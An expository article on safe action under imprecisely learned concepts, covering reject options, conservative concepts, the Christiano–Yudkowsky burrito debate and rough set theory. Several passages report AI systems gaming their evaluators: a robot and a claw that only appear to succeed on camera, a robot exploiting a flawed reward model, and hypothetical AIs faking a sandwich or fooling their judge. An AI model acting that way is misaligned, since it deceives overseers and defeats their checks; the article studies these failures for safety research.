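# Acting only inside the certain region of an imprecisely learned concept

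## Acting on a concept learned from examples

A learning system can acquire a human concept such as "spam" or "malignant tumour" from examples that people have sorted, without a written definition. The learned concept is an approximation that tends to match people's judgement on cases close to the examples but can depart from it anywhere else. This matters a good deal when the system is an agent, meaning that it uses the concept to choose actions. An old and natural proposal is to let the agent act only on cases that surely fall under the concept. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and AI safety have worked out several versions of this rule, which differ mainly in how they define "surely". The difficulty is to get a safety guarantee that holds even when the agent is highly capable and still leaves it something to do.

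Suppose someone shows an agent ten burritos, all good to eat, and ten things that are not burritos, and then asks it for another burrito. The agent controls a machine that can assemble food in many ways. AI safety researchers call this the burrito problem, and *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes the task as making burritos that resemble the examples but need not be identical to them. The machine could make a burrito with the same tortilla and beans and slightly more rice, which would plainly be fine, or a bowl of soup, which would plainly be wrong. Other options are less clear, such as a burrito the size of a thumbnail, one wrapped in rice paper, or one that looks perfect but contains an additive found in none of the twenty examples. The agent must decide which of these count, although its examples include nothing like them.

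### The terms

An *instance* is one thing the learner has to judge, described by its measured features, and a *label* is the verdict on it. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty. Each papaya is an instance with two features, colour and softness, and its label is "tasty" or "not tasty". *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses a medical example in which the instance is a tumour described by two measurements, such as a proportion of concave points of 0.17 and a smallest nucleus perimeter of 152 micrometres, and its label is "malignant".

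A *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate concepts that the learner considers. For the papayas, it might contain every rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. One such rectangle accepts fruit that is between orange and red and neither hard nor mushy. *Realisability* is the assumption that the true concept is in the class. If the tasty papayas fill a disc on the chart, no rectangle matches them exactly, so the assumption is false no matter how many papayas the newcomer eats.

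Assuming realisability and examples drawn independently from one distribution, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a standard guarantee. Call a hypothesis bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over a finite class H bounds the chance that any bad hypothesis fits all the data by |H|e^(−εm). This chance is at most δ if m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a thousand hypotheses, with ε and δ both at 1%, 1,152 examples are enough.

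This is an *average guarantee* that the newcomer will misjudge at most one in a hundred of the papayas that come to market, without identifying which ones. A *pointwise guarantee* would hold for each accepted papaya separately, and much of the interest in acting only on sure cases is that it might provide one.

*Exchangeability* is the assumption that the cases already seen and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Drawing burritos from a well-shaken bag satisfies it, since an unusual one is as likely to come out first as last. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, exchangeable cases share one distribution but need not be independent (taking one burrito out of the bag changes the odds for the next), so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. It fails if ten burritos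 came from a restaurant and the agent designed the eleventh, because the order is no longer a random shuffle.

*Distribution shift* is a change between training and use in the cases, or in how labels attach to them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms. In covariate shift, the features change but the link from features to labels stays the same, as when the training photographs show dogs on grass and a later one shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, that link changes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. Low error in training carries over to new conditions only if some relation connects the two, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, adds that this relation has to be testable, plausible or enforced through the way people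 collect the data. For an agent that makes things, shift is close to normal, because the agent picks its own instances and nothing requires it to pick the kind that people would have made.

### Three regions and a rule

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) describes a learner that produces a program with three possible answers: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". These answers divide all cases into three regions. The *certain region* holds the cases that surely fall under the concept, given the agent's evidence. A second region holds the cases that surely fall outside it, and the *boundary region* holds the rest. Because the regions depend on evidence, a burrito with an unknown additive can move from the boundary region into the certain region when the agent learns that the additive is salt, even though the burrito hasn't changed.

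The rule is then to act only in the certain region and *abstain* elsewhere, by doing nothing, asking someone or falling back on a default. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form as a function that maps each instance to either a label or a special rejection symbol. Schuster likens this symbol to what philosophers call suspended judgement, a neutral stance that is neither belief nor disbelief. The agent in the kitchen makes neither soup nor the thumbnail burrito, but it might be worth asking the owner about the burrito, whereas asking about the soup would waste the owner's time.

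Engineers already widely use a statistical form of the rule. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent that executes a tool call (a command to an outside program) or defers to a human, a moderation system that blocks a comment or leaves it alone, and a clinical model that commits to a diagnosis or passes the patient on. In the paper's formal setting, each system computes a reliability score for each case and acts when the score clears a threshold. The cases above the threshold serve as the certain region, though a high score falls short of certainty. How far short depends on how the designer chose the threshold and on what data.

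### Two reasons for not being sure

A case can fall in the boundary region because the learner has too little evidence. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect brightness. An American tank in sunshine is a boundary case because "type of tank" and "brightness" both fit all the examples but classify this one differently. A single labelled picture on which the two concepts differ would show which is correct. Rivest and Sloan give a rarer example from US income tax, in which a learner who has been taught the concept of a dependent encounters an underage great-great-great-granddaughter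 whose intervening ancestors have all died. In their model, the concept always has a correct answer, so every "I don't know" reflects ignorance that further teaching could remove.

Other cases are unsettled because the concept itself is unsettled, which philosophers treat as vagueness. For example, people who can see everything about a bowl of burrito filling with no tortilla will still disagree over whether it is a burrito. Ten thousand more labelled bowls would give a precise estimate of how many people say yes, but they would not make any fact about the bowl clearer.

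Asking whether more data would help is not a reliable way to tell the two situations apart. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *novelty rejection*, where a case is too unlike the training examples, from *ambiguity rejection*, where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and labels in some region. Novelty is a lack of evidence. Ambiguity includes cases where the true concept lies outside the hypothesis class, and cases where instances with the same recorded features carry different labels. More examples of the same kind resolve neither, even though the concept may be definite in both. Two papayas can match in colour and softness while only one is tasty, and smell, which nobody recorded, might have distinguished them. In the data, the papayas and the burrito bowl both appear as a patch of mixed labels. The remedy for the papayas is a new measurement, for a hypothesis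 class that is too poor it is a richer one, and for the bowl it is somebody's decision about how to use the word.

### Soundness, coverage and assumptions

Any proposal for acting on sure cases has to face three tests. Is it sound? How much coverage is left? What must one assume?

*Soundness* means that every case the agent accepts falls under the concept. Rivest and Sloan use "reliable" for a slightly stronger property, which also requires every "No" to be correct. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the agent acts instead of abstaining. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability mass, under a fixed distribution, of the cases on which the classifier does not abstain, so a confident "No" counts towards coverage. For an agent that makes things, the useful measure is the share of candidates it is prepared to make.

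Suppose the kitchen machine offers 1,000 candidate recipes, of which 600 are good burritos. An agent that accepts 400, of which 392 are good, has 40% coverage and a 2% error rate among accepted cases. It is fairly accurate but not sound, because it accepts eight bad recipes. A stricter agent that accepts 150, all of them good, is sound on this batch at 15% coverage. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against coverage as the acceptance threshold changes.

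Soundness and full coverage are each easy to achieve alone. An agent that never acts is perfectly sound because it accepts no cases, so none can be wrong. Rivest and Sloan note that a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, without looking at any examples, meets their definition of reliable. An agent gets full coverage by always acting, but then, in the kitchen example, 400 of its 1,000 dishes are not good burritos.

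A less obvious failure is close to the first of these. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that answers "tasty" only for papayas identical to tasty ones in its training data. They use it to illustrate overfitting, because it makes no mistakes on the training examples but is wrong about half of all new papayas on an island where half are tasty. All of those mistakes are tasty papayas that it rejects. If the predictor decides which papayas to eat, it will never choose a bad one, but it will almost never eat another papaya. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with a system that has seen scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and counts only those as screwdrivers. The system may report that it is unable to make a screwdriver, because it cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scans.

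Rivest and Sloan therefore paired reliability with usefulness, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, the program answers "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of cases. They achieved both, but their method's requirements show why the third test is needed. A helpful teacher has to break the concept into simple pieces and teach them one at a time, and the correct formula for each piece has to be on the learner's list of candidates. This last requirement is realisability again. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) records that, under realisability, a selective classifier can have zero error on the part of the domain it covers. Without realisability, all the candidates on the list can agree on a wrong answer.

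Statistical certificates depend on different assumptions and guarantee less. Priye and colleagues consider a gate whose accepted outputs must be right at least 90% of the time. If its true error rate is 5%, an engineer needs 179 accepted test examples to have an 80% chance of certifying it, allowing a 5% chance of a false certificate. The number needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the 10% limit. When fifty groups of cases are certified at once, it rises from 450 examples per group at a 5% error rate to 13,407 at 9%. The certificate bounds only the average error rate, at 10%, for cases from the same distribution as the test examples.

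Whether one in ten is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake does, and wrong acceptances and wrong refusals seldom do equal harm. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* gives spam filtering as a setting where false positives are the serious errors, and medical diagnosis as one where no prediction may be better than an incorrect one. The difference is greater when one of the mistakes can't be undone, as with poisoning. If the agent refuses a good burrito, the owner misses a meal but can still check the recipe and approve it tomorrow. Let a good burrito be worth 1 and a poisonous one be worth −L, and let p be the probability that a candidate is poisonous. Acting beats refusing only if (1 − p) exceeds pL, so p must be below 1/(1 + L). If L is a million, the agent needs to be surer than 999,999 in a million that the burrito is safe, far more than a 90% or even a 99% certificate offers. This is why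 Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "zero significant mistakes" after some initial period, which they admit look extreme by the ordinary standards of machine learning. The argument assumes that refusing leaves things roughly as they were. If a clinical model declines to diagnose a fast-moving infection, the patient remains in danger unless a doctor picks up the case in time.

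## Conservative concepts and narrow boundaries

When accepting a bad case does far more harm than refusing a good one, an obvious response is to draw the concept's boundary tightly around the examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed this as a research problem on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines a *conservative concept* as one that has a simple boundary and admits as few instances as possible. Yudkowsky had in mind a very capable AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, such as making a burrito.

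Suppose a person has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", which also admits −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" takes a little longer to state and admits only nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" drops 9 and 15, leaving seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule that fits, but it admits no new numbers. Yudkowsky counts the second and third rules as conservative and rejects the fourth because it isn't simple.

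A commenter on a companion page, Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, doubted that the list of four is more complex than "primes from 3 to 19". Anyone stating the prime rule from scratch has to define "prime", and seven labelled numbers may be too few to justify the extra length. This objection matters because it makes simplicity depend on the language in which the learner writes its rules. A learner without a short word for "prime" may choose the list over the prime rule, and will then never offer a fifth number.

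Another reader suggested that ordinary machine learning already covers the idea, through a loss that penalises false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and also penalises complexity. This doesn't help with the seven numbers, because all four rules classify every labelled number correctly. The error penalties are therefore zero, and the complexity penalty alone decides in favour of "all odd numbers". Getting a narrow rule requires a penalty for each unlabelled case that the rule admits. The reason, given in a reply on the page, is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers haven't noticed, so the simplest rule that fits them may not be the one the designers meant.

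### Smiling faces and poisoned burritos

One very early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from everything else in the training data might also include a microscopic smile made of a few molecules. An AI that wanted as many smiles as possible could make far more of those than of whole faces. Like 9^999, the molecular smile satisfies the rule but resembles the examples in no other way. A conservative concept might include only smiles on the faces of people who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky says this would not solve the problem, because an AI that kept to familiar smiles produced by familiar means might still give people heroin.

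Suppose an AI learns the concept "burrito" from five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisoned. The simplest rule for separating the two groups would leave out "not poisonous", because it doesn't help tell them apart. The designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still accept one with ricin. If they add ricin too, it might accept one with radioactive iodine-131. Each new negative example rules out little more than the poison it contains, and someone has to think of that poison first. Conservatism is meant to rely on the positive examples instead. Those contain no poison, so a rule narrow enough to exclude unfamiliar ingredients would also exclude the poisons that nobody thought of.

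Labelled failures have the same problem in robotics. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that receive a reward when a classifier labels a camera image as a success. These robots can learn to reach states that are unlike any in the classifier's training data and are wrongly scored as successes. Preventing this in advance would require a set of failures covering the entire state space, which nobody can supply. Singh and colleagues instead had the robot show its user, at regular intervals, the unlabelled state with the highest success score and ask whether it was a success. With 25 to 75 questions per run, robots learned to drape cloth and put books on a shelf. Asking about the states with the least certain classifications worked less well, because the false positives that needed removing were among the highest-scoring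 states.

A comment under the blog post *Communicating concepts in value learning* gives a harder version of the burrito example. An AI with superhuman engineering ability has studied millions of good burritos and millions of bad burritos and other objects, and must now build something more like the first group than the second. Every example in both groups is something that people or nature could already make. A burrito containing a tiny self-replicating robot, or a toxin that has never existed before, is new in that one respect but otherwise matches the good burritos, so a measure of overall similarity groups it with them. The post's author replied that even a superintelligence might not learn a feature for "safe to eat" from a million scans of burritos, but would be more likely to if it could also watch people eat them and see what happened next.

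A boundary has to be narrow in the right respects. Suppose an AI learns what a burrito is from examples and measures distance from them by the weight of each ingredient. A burrito with ten extra grams of rice would then be further from the examples than one with a lethal dose of botulinum toxin, which weighs less than a grain of rice. A ban on every molecule absent from the examples would exclude the toxin, but also a new brand of hot sauce.

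The difficulty is much smaller where a few measurements capture most of what matters. Offline optimisation is the task of finding a better design from a fixed record of old ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies the main hazard as the search entering regions where the learned model is unreliable. One remedy, Conservative Objective Models, penalises optimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses a simpler one. It measures how far each candidate wing lies from its 20 nearest neighbours among the training designs and forbids any shape beyond a threshold fixed beforehand from calibration data. An external test of 60 runs then checked whether this narrow boundary was strict enough. The engineers already knew that wing geometry was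 what mattered, whereas nobody has a comparable list of measurements for a burrito made by a machine that can arrange molecules.

### Causes and images

A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in photographs, and a concept defined on photographs will then accept both or neither, however narrow it is. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to draw the boundary within its model of what caused its sensory data, so that the concept classifies the burritos themselves.

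A comment on the page of open subproblems relays a case from Chelsea Finn, one of Singh's co-authors. Researchers demonstrated a task to a robot, which the commenter recalled as putting a block into a slot. They trained the robot to recognise success and then to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. Adding the positions of the robot's joints to its input fixed the problem. This account is second-hand, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar published case. People watched a simulated claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Both fixes added information that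 helped distinguish real success from something that looked the same on camera, and both were made after someone had noticed the failure.

Models that judge images are still a common source of reward. In *PAKT* (2026), robots that insert pegs and assemble parts earn a reward whenever a classifier's score for the camera image exceeds 0.85. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such rewards can go wrong. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores video frames against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

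The flaw was easy to miss before training. When comparing a success and a failure from the untrained robot, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. That record is a concept defined on causes, and the researchers had it only because they built the simulated world themselves.

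Taylor and colleagues sketch how an AI without such a record might learn a goal defined on the state of the world. A person puts a sandwich in a room while the AI watches, and the AI's world model represents the result as a state G. The AI then scores any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

where φ condenses a very detailed state into a short list of features. The score is highest when those features match G's, so everything depends on what φ keeps.

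Suppose the AI puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. Its present observations match G, but moving the camera would reveal the picture. If φ has to keep whatever helps predict future observations, the fake and the real sandwich will probably have different features. This fails if the AI feeds its own sensors a complete virtual reality, because then every future observation matches too. Taylor and colleagues suggest also using past observations. Just before entering the virtual reality, the AI could still have seen that the table was empty, so the features at that moment were far from G's. If the features may change only a little from one moment to the next, they must still be far from G's just after entry. Taylor and colleagues offer this as a direction for research. The details would be hard to get right, because the limit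 on change has to be loose enough for a real sandwich to register when it arrives.

### Preferring the usual means

An AI could aim to make an ordinary burrito and still make it in an alarming way. *Conservative planning* applies the same preference to the steps of a plan. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them, because that is how people usually make burritos, and does not build nanomachines to assemble one. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that watches human players run around in a video game and then has to move a box to the far end of a room. The AI can fly, but it plans to stay on the ground, as the players did.

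This is meant as a backstop for when another safeguard fails. Suppose an AI is told to paint cars pink with few side effects, and its measure of side effects has a loophole that would let it turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. That plan would include a step such as taking stars apart for material. No approved plan has contained a step like that, so the AI would not carry it out automatically.

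Yudkowsky distinguishes between an AI that looks for a plan with few or no unusual steps and one that looks for the best plan and flags the unusual steps for its user to check. Flagging is useful when the unusual plan is better in some other way, for instance if the nanomachine would disturb the surroundings less than any kitchen would. But it relies on the judgment of the user, who may know a lot about cooking and nothing about nanomachines.

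Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a list of principles for a limited AI, which he wrote for a work of fiction, as he explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. One principle in the list, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, is to solve a problem with an ordinary banana if possible, rather than one genetically engineered for the purpose. The solution should be unsurprising but not the least surprising one, since anything at an extreme of normality may be odd in other ways. A burrito that matched the average of all known burritos to the milligram in every ingredient would be unlike any that a cook has ever made. Instructing a planner to minimise unusualness can therefore produce an unusual plan, and it is better to set a limit on how unusual the plan may be.

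Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives a more definite rule in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. He imagines an AI that builds plans out of familiar pieces and has learned to predict a reward for each piece. It could score a whole plan by the average of those predictions or by the lowest. If four pieces score 3, 3, 3 and −1, the average is 2 and the plan looks attractive, but the lowest score is −1 and the AI rejects the plan. Under the second rule, one bad piece is enough to rule out a plan, so doing nothing must always count as acceptable in case every plan is rejected.

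Byrnes worries about where to set the threshold for an objection, because the AI can't act if it is too strict and misses things that matter if it is too lax. Longer plans are also more likely to be vetoed. If each piece of a good plan has an independent 1% chance of raising a false objection, a plan of 100 pieces has only a 37% chance of raising none. The problem is therefore worst for long, ambitious tasks, where people would most want a capable AI.

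### Screwdrivers and unambiguous cases

Taylor, Yudkowsky and their two co-authors applied the idea to machine learning in their 2016 research agenda. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system optimises a function of many variables, but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those other variables. An AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might learn a concept of a screwdriver that doesn't include size. If small screwdrivers are cheaper to make, it will make extremely tiny ones, though its users wanted something "pretty average".

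Existing methods fail to keep an AI inside the region where a learned concept is certain. The simplest method is to train a classifier and have the AI make whatever scores highest as a screwdriver. A classifier needs negative examples like those it will meet in use, but a search for high scores finds strange objects that hardly appear in any training set. Researchers can add such objects with correct labels, but many are hard for people to judge, and neural networks trained on them can still be fooled by others. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour, has a similar problem. By default it also finds a simple way to separate good from bad, and maximising the inferred reward leads back to the edges of the concept.

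Generative adversarial training is instead too conservative. One network, the actor, makes objects, and another, the critic, is trained to tell them from real examples. An object that gets past a good critic should be close to the real thing. But detecting a difference is often easier than removing it, so an actor that lacks the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers may never satisfy the critic. The method is then safe but allows almost no new objects. Taylor and colleagues consider a compromise in which the new object has to match the examples only on their important features, which a second method extracts by compressing the data. The paint might then stop mattering, but the compression network may miss some important features and treat a bizarre object as a match.

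Their most promising suggestion is to define the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. This set is the certain region, which connects the problem to research on learners that know what they know. In the example with seven labelled numbers, suppose the candidate rules are "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". All three include 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so these numbers are unambiguously positive. If the learner also considers "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", just the original four remain. The definition no longer requires weighing simplicity against narrowness, but it does require deciding which candidate rules to consider.

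Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts, which are neither as small as possible nor as simple as possible, are a *natural kind* that a general method could capture or just a label for several separate intuitions. The wing, burrito and smile cases lend this doubt some support, because in each one somebody had to know what mattered before they could say which boundary was narrow. Being close to the training examples depends on shape for the wing, on what the ingredients do to a person for the burrito, and on why the person is smiling for the smile. No agreed general definition has emerged since, and the topic page *Conservatism (AI)* on the AI Alignment Forum, one of the field's main discussion sites, is still a stub.

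### Whether a good judge makes conservatism unnecessary

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about the burrito problem in comments on Arbital in March 2016. Christiano (2016) first proposed that the AI should instead hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing that is most probably a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like by any single standard. For example, a learner might give 60% to "all odd numbers", 30% to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and 10% to "primes from 3 to 19". Then 21 belongs to the category with probability 60%, 9 with 90%, and 7 with certainty. The learner therefore offers 7, a conservative choice, without having been told to be conservative.

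Yudkowsky was not convinced that the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. The AI might raise the probability by removing all staleness and then keep going in the same direction, past anything people would recognise as fresh. The hypothesis "a burrito can't be too fresh" would prevent this, but nothing ensures that the mixture contains it. Likewise, a learner whose only rule is "all odd numbers" gives 9^999 the same probability as 7. He also suggested that an AI that had modelled the human labellers might make a weird object whose appearance left them absolutely certain it was a burrito. He conceded that trying to satisfy all the hypotheses might amount to conservatism, given enough imagination in coming up with them. But for systems not far beyond human ability, he thought that training for narrowness directly might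 be the easier engineering problem.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two readings of the task. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the second, a burrito is whatever some actual process for identifying burritos would accept given enough time, and people hope only that the AI makes no mistakes about what that process would accept.

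Christiano's case against conservatism concerns the second reading. It assumes a judge good enough for its verdicts to define success. The learner earns reward for making burritos that the judge would accept, so it loses reward by making a bad one. Anyone who hopes to teach conservative concepts must already believe that "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn. A learner can then earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, and Christiano concluded that it would behave well without separate work on conservatism. This conclusion depends on the learning algorithm finding the safe concept before it makes a serious mistake, and he thought there was a strong case for trusting it to do so.

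In his reply, Yudkowsky questioned the judge. He thought generalising cautiously from a few sample burritos was a much simpler problem than defining an ideal standard for burritos, which might have to cover every poison that people could detect with unlimited computing power. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI could neither seize nor fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

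Christiano answered that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought the judge probably need only be somewhat more powerful than the burrito maker, which he considered practical. If the judge examines a random 1% of burritos and uses 50 times the maker's resources on each, judging adds only 50% to the total resources used. The judge could also assess the steps of a plan before the AI takes them, and inspect the maker's computation and training. Even so, he did not think that people could simply ask the judge about the burrito, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

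Experiments with robots have since supplied some evidence for both men's views. The users in Singh's experiments could judge draped cloth adequately, and a few dozen of their answers achieved what a conservative concept was supposed to achieve. The people who watched the claw were far more intelligent than it was, but they misjudged what it was doing because they saw it from only one angle. A judge more powerful than the maker can still fail if it can't see the facts that matter, which is a good reason to let it inspect the maker's computation.

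Randomly checking 1% of burritos is also better suited to training than to protection. If one burrito in 10,000 is poisonous, the checks will catch only 1% of the poisonous ones, and people will be served the rest. Checking every burrito would prevent this, but judging the burritos would then take 50 times as many resources as making them.

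## Rough sets and certainty relative to visible features

Defining the certain region as the set of unambiguous cases leaves open what makes a case unambiguous. Rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, gives one answer using only recorded features. A case is certain if everything on record with the same combination of features falls under the concept. This gives a short definition of the certain region and a pointwise guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the things already on record.

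In *Rudiments of rough sets*, Pawlak and Skowron (2007) say the main advantage of rough set theory is that it needs little besides the data. For example, the user doesn't have to supply a probability distribution. The user also doesn't have to decide how simple a rule is, a judgment that caused trouble for conservative concepts.

### Granules and approximations

The theory starts from a table with a row for each object and a column for each feature. Suppose an agent has a table of ten foods. It lists the colour and skin of each one, and somebody has tested which are edible. Grouping the identical rows gives:

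| Items | Colour | Skin | Edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | red | smooth | all three |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | red | rough | 4, 5 and 6, but not 7 |
| 8, 9 | white | rough | neither |
| 10 | green | smooth | yes |

Two objects x and y are *indiscernible* if a(x) = a(y) for every recorded feature a, where a(x) is the value of feature a for object x. This relation divides the objects in the table into *granules*, groups with identical records. The ten foods form four granules, one for each line above. Items 4 and 7 share a granule, so an agent that sees only colour and skin can't tell them apart, although only one of them is safe to eat.

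Let X be the set of objects that fall under the concept, and let G(x) be the granule that contains x. Pawlak's definitions are then

lower(X) = {x : G(x) ⊆ X}

upper(X) = {x : G(x) ∩ X ≠ ∅}

boundary(X) = upper(X) − lower(X)

accuracy(X) = |lower(X)| / |upper(X)|

The *lower approximation* of X contains the objects that certainly belong to X, because every object with the same record does. The *upper approximation* contains the objects that possibly belong to X, because at least one object with the same record does.

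Seven of the ten foods are edible, so X contains items 1 to 6 and item 10. The red smooth granule and the green smooth granule lie wholly inside X, which makes the lower approximation {1, 2, 3, 10}, or four items. The red rough granule lies partly inside X. It joins the other two in the upper approximation, which therefore has eight items, and the boundary region is {4, 5, 6, 7}. The two white items are surely outside the concept. The accuracy ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. (Pawlak originally counted granules instead of items, which would give 2/3.)

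The ratio called "accuracy" equals 1 when there is no boundary region and 0 when there are no sure cases. The name is misleading, because the ratio does not measure how often the agent is right. It also differs from coverage, which is 40% here because the agent accepts four of these ten foods. *Rough Sets* (Pawlak, Grzymala-Busse and colleagues, 1995) calls coverage the quality of the lower approximation.

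*A Review of Rough Set Models* (Yao, Wong and Lin, 1997) includes an example with three objects, a, b and c, in which the ratio can reach 0. Objects b and c are indiscernible, so if the concept applies to b alone, the lower approximation is empty and the upper one is {b, c}. An agent with this table would never act, even though a third of the objects fall under the concept.

The proof that the lower approximation is sound for the table takes two lines:

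If x is in lower(X), then G(x) ⊆ X by definition.

Every object matches itself, so x is in G(x), and therefore x is in X.

The guarantee holds for each object individually and involves no probabilities. Yao and colleagues point out that it depends only on each object being related to itself, so it still holds if "identical" is loosened to "similar".

The lower approximation is also the largest region that a sound rule can accept using the recorded features. Any rule based on colour and skin has to treat items with the same colour and skin alike, so it accepts or refuses whole granules. If it accepted the red rough granule to get items 4, 5 and 6, it would also accept item 7. The agent therefore has to abstain on those three edible foods, however it uses the two features.

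### Items outside the table

The agent has to judge new items, but the proof covers only the ten foods in the table. Suppose it finds an eleventh item that is red and smooth, like items 1 to 3, but poisonous. The new item matches the first granule on every recorded feature, so the agent accepts it. If somebody later adds item 11 to the table with the correct label, only three of the four red smooth items will be edible, so the whole granule will move to the boundary region and the lower approximation will shrink to item 10. This correction is right, but it comes after the poisoning. As with the burrito judged from photographs, the error occurs because the table has no column that would show the poison.

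Item 10 has a different weakness because it is the only green smooth food on record. It is still classed as just as certain as items 1 to 3, since the definition depends on whether a granule contains an exception, not on how many objects were checked.

An example in the 1995 article by Pawlak and colleagues shows how two new cases can remove such certainty. A table records headache and temperature for six patients, three of whom have flu. No two patients have the same record, so each is alone in a granule, every case is certain and the accuracy ratio is 1. Two patients are then added, each with the same record as an earlier patient but the opposite diagnosis. One has no headache, a high temperature and flu, and the other has no headache, a very high temperature and no flu. Those two records no longer determine whether a patient has flu, so the number of patients who surely have it falls from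 three to two, and the accuracy ratio falls from 1 to 1/3.

An item can also have a combination of features that isn't in the table, such as a food that is white and smooth or green and rough. Such an item has no granule, so the definitions don't classify it. This is the least dangerous of the three problems for an agent, because it can notice that the combination is new and abstain, while it has no way of noticing that item 11 is different.

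Soundness would carry over to new objects if the concept always applied to either all or none of the objects with the same recorded features. One observation would then be enough to classify a whole granule, so item 10 would establish that green smooth things are edible. This assumption is a form of realisability, because it requires the true concept to be in the hypothesis class, which consists of every set that can be built from whole granules. A table can refute the assumption but can't establish it. The ten foods refute it, because items 4 and 7 have the same recorded features and only one is edible. An agent that trusts the red smooth granule is therefore assuming that the features determine edibility there, although they don't in the neighbouring granule that contains items 4 and 7.

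### Adding and removing features

The obvious remedy is to record more features. A new feature can split granules but never merge them, and if a granule lies inside X, so do the pieces it splits into. The lower approximation of X in the table can therefore only grow or stay the same. Suppose the agent also records taste and finds that item 7 is the only bitter food. The red rough granule splits into three edible items and one inedible one. The lower approximation grows from four items to seven, the boundary region disappears and the accuracy ratio becomes 1.

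*Rough sets* (Pawlak, Wong and Ziarko, 1988) includes a table of eight cars that shows how adding features can leave a rule with fewer observations to support it. The table uses size, engine and colour to predict whether a car's top speed is low, medium or high. Size alone determines the top speed of three cars, because all three full-size cars are fast and form one granule. Adding engine type raises the number of determined cases to four, but each of those cars is then alone in its granule. The rule that full-size diesel cars are fast therefore rests on one observation, whereas the broader rule that full-size cars are fast rested on three. Adding colour determines no further cases. Two white compact cars with petrol engines remain indiscernible, though one is fast and the other is slow.

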